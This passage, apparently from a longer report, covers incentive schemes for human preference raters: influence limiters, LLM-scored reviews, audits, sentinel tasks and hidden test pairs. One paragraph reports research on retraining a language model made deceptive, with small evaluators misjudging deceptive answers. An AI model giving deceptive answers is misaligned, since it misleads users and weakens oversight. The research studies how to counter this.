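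Their algorithm, the *influence limiter*, gives each new account a small allowance of influence. Ratings that improve predictions add to it, and ratings that worsen them reduce it. Before using a rating, the algorithm shrinks its effect so that it can't do more damage than the account's remaining allowance. If the starting allowance is c / n, an attacker with n accounts can do at most c of damage in total, however many items they rate. Raters who want the most influence do best to rate honestly, because only ratings that improve predictions increase their allowance.

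In the running example, suppose the operator assumes each rater is right 80% of the time and combines their choices with the model's forecast. An honest rater improves the forecast by 0.067 per pair on average, while a rater who follows the cue makes it worse by 0.048, because the operator treats a repetition of the model's view as new evidence. The honest rater's influence would therefore grow and the imitator's allowance would shrink. Under the weight update scored against the model's label, the imitator instead ended with about six times the honest rater's weight.

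This protection makes the system ignore some of what honest newcomers tell it. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n / c). They also prove that any method with the same protection must lose about that much in the worst case, because a system needs many ratings to tell an informed newcomer from someone guessing at random. Each tenfold increase in the number of fake accounts the system must withstand, such as from 100 to 1,000, adds the same fixed amount to the loss. Protecting against an unlimited number would require ignoring everyone, so operators who check raters' identities can trust newcomers sooner.

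The influence limiter counts only the immediate effect of each rating. Someone could mislead the system on purpose, wait for later predictions to go wrong, and earn credit for correcting them. Resnick and Sami consider this a bigger threat for recommendation websites than for prediction markets, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can work out how a rating will change future predictions.

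### Written evaluations

A choice between two answers reveals little about how a rater reached it. A written explanation gives the operator more to work with, but two people rarely use the same words, so the operator can't simply count matches. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to measure how much one review helps to predict another. The basic score is

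log P(colleague's review | rater's review),

where the language model supplies the probability. A review that mentions a flaw in a paper's proof makes a colleague's complaint about the same flaw more likely, and so earns more.

But a review that only repeats the paper's abstract also predicts some of the colleague's words. Lu and colleagues therefore propose a second score that gives the language model a synopsis, such as the abstract, along with the rater's review:

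log P(colleague's review | rater's review, synopsis).

Once the language model has the abstract, a shallow review that only repeats it scores no better than no review at all. Careful reviews still score higher than shallow ones because they contain details that the abstract lacks.

Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the language model's predicted probabilities for what reviewers write are close enough to the true ones, which they call a strong assumption. Scores based on a language model may also reward reviewers for having similar writing styles, so they first use a language model to rewrite and summarise each review in a standard form.

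Lu and colleagues tested the scores on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses and on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On both datasets, the basic score fell when they removed information from the reviews in three ways. On the ICLR data, human reviews scored highest on average, followed by reviews from GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. Adding the synopsis increased the penalty for AI-written reviews. These averages don't show how reliably the score would identify one lazy reviewer, and newer language models might do better than either GPT model did. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method would be largely unnecessary if AI reviews became better than careful human ones.

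For preference comparisons, an operator could ask raters to explain their choices, and could use a chatbot's explanation of the same pair as the synopsis. A rater who pasted in a similar explanation would then earn little, provided the operator's chatbot covered most of what the rater's chatbot wrote. The conditional score has the same requirement.

Zhang and colleagues tried a different approach on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 numbers, recording whether it praised, criticised or ignored features such as novelty and clarity. The researchers then removed what each review shared with an AI-written one and measured how similar the remainders were. This distinguished real reviewers from simulated cheaters better than comparing the full reviews did, though they saw a lot of room for improvement. They also tried scoring reviewers by how little their reviews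 resembled the AI one, but this ran into the contrarian problem again, and the results varied widely with how many of the cheaters gave random answers.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply text-based peer prediction to AI systems instead of human raters. A small language model predicts one system's answer, first without and then with another system's answer to the same question. The other system's score is the increase in log probability:

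log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

An answer that doesn't change the small model's prediction therefore scores zero. Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that earlier training had made deceptive. The retraining recovered most of the lost truthfulness, although the model calculating the scores had only 0.135 billion parameters. When the systems were 5 to 20 times the size of the model evaluating them, that model did worse than chance at judging deceptive answers directly. Peer prediction still worked when the systems were more than 100 times the evaluating model's size.

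These results suggest an operator may not need an especially capable language model to score written answers. But the theory behind the method assumes either that all participants start with the same beliefs or that the pool is large and varied. A few hundred raters who use the same chatbot and project guidelines may not be varied enough.

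## Auditing ratings against trusted answers

Paying raters for improving on the model's forecast works only if someone finds out which answer was better. An operator may be able to afford this for some pairs, but not for all. In an *audit*, the operator picks a rating at random and scores it against a trusted answer, such as the verdict of an expert who has read both answers closely. On all other pairs, the rater gets either match pay or a flat sum. Raters know the audit rate, but they must decide how carefully to read each pair before they know whether the operator will audit it.

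### How many ratings to audit

Suppose the operator in the running example audits a share a of ratings. It pays 1 when an audited rating agrees with the trusted answer, and a flat sum W for each unaudited rating. An honest rater is right 80% of the time and earns, on average after effort,

0.80a + (1 − a)W − 0.05.

A rater who follows the cue is right 66% of the time and earns 0.66a + (1 − a)W. The flat-sum term, (1 − a)W, is the same for an honest rater, so honest judgment pays more when 0.14a is greater than 0.05. This requires auditing at least 36% of ratings.

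This whole figure comes from the effort of reading. At any audit rate above zero, raters who have already formed a judgment do best by reporting it. Lehmann makes the same point about proper scoring rules, under which honesty remains the best strategy even when the operator checks answers only occasionally. For example, people asked whether ten studies will replicate have reason to answer honestly if someone might repeat at least one of them.

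Trusted answers can also be wrong. If the expert is right 90% of the time and makes errors unrelated to the cue, the honest rater's advantage in audits shrinks from 0.14 to 0.112, and the operator must audit 45% of ratings. If experts share the raters' bias toward long answers, the operator must audit more.

### Why flat pay needs fewer audits than peer prediction

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that paying for unaudited ratings by peer prediction, which uses other raters' reports to set each rater's pay, doesn't reduce the number of audits needed compared with flat pay. The theorem's main condition is that, if reading took no effort and the operator audited nothing, everyone reporting the low-effort signal would be an equilibrium that paid every rater at least as much as the honest one. They checked methods from a dozen papers, including output agreement, chance correction and the peer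 truth serum, and all met the condition when each value of the low-effort signal was equally common.

The proof compares the audit rates that different goals require.

1. Under flat pay, an honest rater gives up only the effort of reading. The audit rate has to be high enough for the extra audit pay to cover that effort.
2. Under peer prediction, the operator can try to break up a group that reports the cheap signal. The first rater to leave the group gives up agreement with the others as well as the effort, so the audit rate can't be lower than under flat pay.
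3. The operator can instead try to make the honest group better paid than the cheap-signal group. Without audits the honest group earns no more, so audits have to cover any shortfall as well as the effort, and again the rate can't be lower.

Flat pay also gives a stronger guarantee, because above its threshold honesty is a rater's best choice whatever the other raters do. Peer prediction with enough audits guarantees only that no rater does better in another equilibrium than in the honest one.

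In the running example, an operator who uses output agreement on unaudited pairs must audit 80% of ratings before an honest group earns more than a group that follows the cue. A single member of the cue-following group doesn't gain by switching to honest rating until the audit rate reaches 83%. Chance correction gives the same figures because it lowers both groups' earnings by the same amount.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had used flat rewards with audits to run peer grading in a large class for three years, and reported that it worked well. Their comparison counts only audits and ignores the cost of rewards, which suits grades and points better than wages. It also fixes the audit rate in advance, and they suggest that an operator might do better by auditing more when the reports look suspicious.

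Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. In their model, raters choose how hard to work on a continuous scale, and the operator ranks them by score and pays a fixed prize for each rank. They ask what share of tasks an operator would have to audit to motivate raters as well as a given peer-prediction method does. In earlier simulations by two of them, peer prediction could compete with audits of 20% of tasks when raters were already working fairly hard. But they assume that raters truthfully report whatever their effort reveals, so raters in the model can't instead report which answer is longer. The result is useful for tasks without easy cues but provides little evidence about imitation.

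Audits can also support peer prediction from the top down. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues in which teachers check a few students, those students' grades are used to check the next layer, and so on. This would barely work in the running example, because honest judgment pays only slightly more than following the cue when the other rater is honest. The advantage disappears once 7% of the layer above follows the cue. The scheme also requires raters to know which layer they are in.

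### Match pay on the unaudited pairs

The theorem covers only pay calculated from raters' reports, but its reasoning also applies to pay for matching a frozen reward model. The figures below apply that reasoning to the running example and do not come from Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown.

With match pay on unaudited pairs, an honest rater gains 0.14 on each audited pair and loses 0.28 on each unaudited one, where the match rate is 62% rather than 90%. Honesty therefore pays best when

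0.14a − 0.28(1 − a) > 0.05,

which requires auditing 79% of ratings. The rate would still be 67% if reading took no effort at all, because most of the audits are needed to offset the match pay. An operator with trusted answers for four-fifths of its pairs hardly needs raters. Match pay would need no audits only if no available cue reached the 57% break-even point.

A larger payment for each correct audited answer lowers both thresholds. The table keeps match pay at 1 per match.

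| Payment for a correct audited answer | Audits needed with flat pay | Audits needed with match pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 79% |
| 2 | 18% | 59% |
| 5 | 7% | 34% |
| 10 | 4% | 20% |

Under flat pay, the larger bonus costs the operator nothing extra on average. An honest rater still earns about 0.29 per pair in audit bonuses, or about 29 a week for 100 pairs, but in fewer, larger payments. With a bonus of 10, the standard deviation of that weekly total rises from 4.5 to about 17, and the rater gets no bonus one week in 18. These thresholds assume that raters don't mind this risk, although many people paid by the week do.

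Fines would be cheaper. If 4% of pairs were audited and each wrong answer on those pairs drew a fine of 10, a flat payment of 0.13 per pair would cover an honest rater's effort and average fines. But one fine would equal the pay for about 77 pairs. Xu and colleagues note that harsh enough punishments can motivate effort with very few audits, but that pay can't fall below zero in most real applications.

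### Which pairs to audit

Random audits catch imitators inefficiently because the model is right on most pairs, so imitators are right on those pairs too. The table shows how often three kinds of rater give the correct answer, depending on which pairs the operator audits. The last row gives the audit rate at which honest raters earn the most under flat pay with a bonus of 1.

| | Only pairs the model gets right | Only pairs the model gets wrong | Random pairs | Half of each |
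|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges honestly | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follows the cue | 90% | 10% | 66% | 50% |
| Goes against the cue | 10% | 90% | 34% | 50% |
| Audits needed | No rate works | No rate works | 36% | 17% |

On pairs the model gets right, an imitator does better than an honest rater, so an audit made up of such pairs rewards imitation. Auditing only the model's mistakes also fails, because raters who realise what the operator is doing can pick whichever answer the cue counts against, again without reading. An equal mix of the two kinds of pairs makes the cue useless and cuts the number of audits needed by more than half. With match pay on the remaining pairs, the same mix lowers the threshold from 79% to 57%.

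The mix of audited pairs matters more as the model improves. If the model were right 95% of the time, a rater who followed the cue would be right on 86% of random pairs, compared with 80% for an honest rater. Auditing random pairs would then reward raters for following the cue, however large the bonus, even though the operator would learn nothing new from their ratings. The operator would have to choose audit pairs deliberately, or pay raters for how much they improve on the model's forecast on audited pairs.

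In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a related result for people who check an AI system's suggestions. In their model, the system is wrong with probability p. A worker who makes no effort submits its suggestion unchanged, and a worker who makes more effort is more likely to catch a mistake. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as p falls. More elaborate rules based on accuracy, including random checks and comparisons with other workers, can slow this growth but not stop it.

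They propose planting *sentinel tasks*, on which the system's suggestion is wrong and the operator knows the right answer, and paying workers a bonus b for each one they get right. In the simplest case, a worker who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a mistake with probability e, at a cost of e²/2. If sentinels make up a share ρ of tasks, a risk-neutral worker chooses e = ρb.

An operator using accuracy pay alone would have to pay 5 per correct answer to get an effort of 0.5 if the system were wrong 10% of the time, and 50 if it were wrong 1% of the time. With sentinels making up 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5 at either error rate and bonuses average 0.25 per task.

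With only two possible answers, however, a worker could collect every sentinel bonus by always reversing the suggestion. The model does not include this strategy. For preference comparisons, the operator would also need to pay for correct answers on hidden pairs where the suggestion is right.

### How many test pairs identify an imitator

Operators can find imitators as well as discourage them, if they want to, by testing raters on pairs the model gets wrong. In the running example, an honest rater is right on 80% of these pairs and an imitator on 10%, so a short test is enough. If the test has seven pairs and requires four correct answers to pass, 97% of honest raters pass and 0.3% of imitators do. With random pairs, the operator would need about 105 to separate the two groups with error rates of 5%.

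Adding seven pairs that the model gets right, with the same pass mark, would catch raters who always go against the cue. About 93% of honest raters would pass both halves of the test. A quarter of raters who answer at random would also pass both, so a test for carelessness has to be longer. Raters who imitate the model only some of the time are also harder to catch. Someone who reads half the pairs and follows the cue on the rest would be right on 45% of the pairs the model gets wrong, and would pass that half of the test 39% of the time.

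To find the model's mistakes, someone has to check its labels. In the running example, an expert would find about ten mistakes in 33 random pairs. If the model were right 95% of the time, the expert would have to check about 200 pairs to find ten. The operator can then give the same pairs to every rater, so the expert doesn't have to check new ones for each, but this makes it easier for raters to warn each other about them.

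Test pairs work only if raters can't recognise them. If 17% of pairs were tests, a rater who could spot them would read only those, collect the full bonus and save five-sixths of the effort. The reward model's mistakes may be easy to recognise, particularly if the operator keeps using pairs in which a long, confident answer is plainly wrong.

Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of sentinels. The operator can alter the system's suggestions, which is easy to do in bulk, but the altered suggestions have to resemble natural mistakes. The operator can also reuse past mistakes that people have corrected, which look natural but are limited in number. Preference raters often see no suggestion that could be altered, so past mistakes are the more practical source for them.

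### Trials and contracts for preference raters

Liu, Cai and colleagues used hidden test questions in a trial with 90 people on Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two answers nine times, and two of the nine were test questions. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both test questions right received a bonus worth half that amount. The instructions said that a test question would look similar to the others.

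Among the 45 people whose test questions looked like ordinary pairs, those who passed were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed, a gap of 11 points. Among the 45 whose test questions told them which answer to select, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7 points. The researchers offered everyone a bonus, so the trial can't show whether the bonus made people more careful.

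The trial also couldn't have exposed raters who imitated the reward model, since a reward model gave its answer to each of the two test questions a probability above 99.99%. A perfect imitator would also have scored 100% on the other seven pairs, because the researchers used only pairs where a reward model gave the human-preferred answer a probability above 90%. Adding pairs that experts know the model gets wrong would fix this, though the operator couldn't find such pairs by looking for the model's most confident answers.

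Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two ways to pay raters who dislike risk. One gives a bonus for reaching a pass mark, and the other raises pay in proportion to the share of checks passed. For each, they calculate how much worse off the operator is than if it could directly observe the quality of a rater's work. With n checks, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a pass-mark bonus and 1/n with proportional pay, and no contract can shrink it faster than 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss by about 56% with the bonus and 75% with proportional pay.

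The pass mark does worse because raters aim just above it. As the operator checks more ratings, raters can safely lower their effort closer to the mark, so their risk of failing through bad luck falls slowly. If raters didn't mind risk, the operator could get the ideal result from a single check. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that pass marks do give the operator clearer control over the quality raters choose. Both papers assume that careless raters answer more or less at random, so neither contract protects against raters who follow a cue that passes the checks.

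### When there may be no right answer

The hardest objection to audits is that many comparisons are matters of taste. If 60% of careful readers prefer the warmer of two condolence letters, an audit that treats the warmer letter as the correct answer would count the other 40% as wrong. It would also give raters a reason to guess the preferences of the experts who supply the trusted answers, instead of predicting the reward model's scores, and they still wouldn't be judging for themselves.

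Comparing ratings with a panel of experts' answers measures agreement with people the operator has chosen to trust, which can be what the operator wants. In *InstructGPT*, an early project to train language models on human feedback, OpenAI aimed to follow its researchers' preferences. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), it generally turned away candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In such a project, a researcher's verdict is a valid trusted answer even on a question of style.

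If the operator wants to learn what people in general prefer, a panel can supply trusted answers only where careful people agree. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots know when to apply a user's stored preferences, kept only the cases on which all three annotators agreed. For example, it dropped cases in which unusual formatting in a formal message might seem helpful to some readers and out of place to others. Panels also take a lot of time. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-using AI agents, had three people independently label each item and write down their reasons, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours.

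Repeated questions, which ask raters to judge some pairs twice, measure consistency and need no panel. Liu, Wang and colleagues favour them for matters of taste, because a careful rater with unusual preferences can still pass. If careful people split 70 to 30 on every pair, a careful rater agrees with an equally careful expert only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone flipping coins. In the small test, people repeated their own choices only 68% of the time after three days. Even if careful raters were no more consistent than that, the operator would need roughly a fifth as many repeated questions as expert checks to tell them from coin-flippers.

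But repeating questions doesn't catch raters who imitate the reward model. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and would outscore honest raters on this check. Inconsistent answers also aren't always careless. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work systematically shift their choices.

Later outcomes, such as whether the code ran or the traffic prediction came true, show whether an answer worked. Raters can't easily game this check by imitating the reward model, because the model doesn't decide the outcomes. Hao and Duan's weight update relies on such outcomes. Even when outcomes exist, comparisons are harder to check, because a user who follows one answer's advice usually never finds out what the other would have led to. Outcomes also can't show which of two poems is better.

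Lehmann points out that a purely self-interested person who gets flat pay and no score would make no effort, even if the task required very little. Real people often do make an effort, as most of those on flat pay did in the trick-or-treat experiment, but without a score the operator can't tell which ones.

An operator can combine flat pay with audits by hiding pairs with clear answers among pairs that are matters of taste. Raters then have to read each pair at least far enough to see which kind it is. If it's a matter of taste, they can be fairly sure that it isn't a test. Under flat pay they then have nothing to gain by misreporting their preference, while under match pay they would still do better to guess the reward model's preference.
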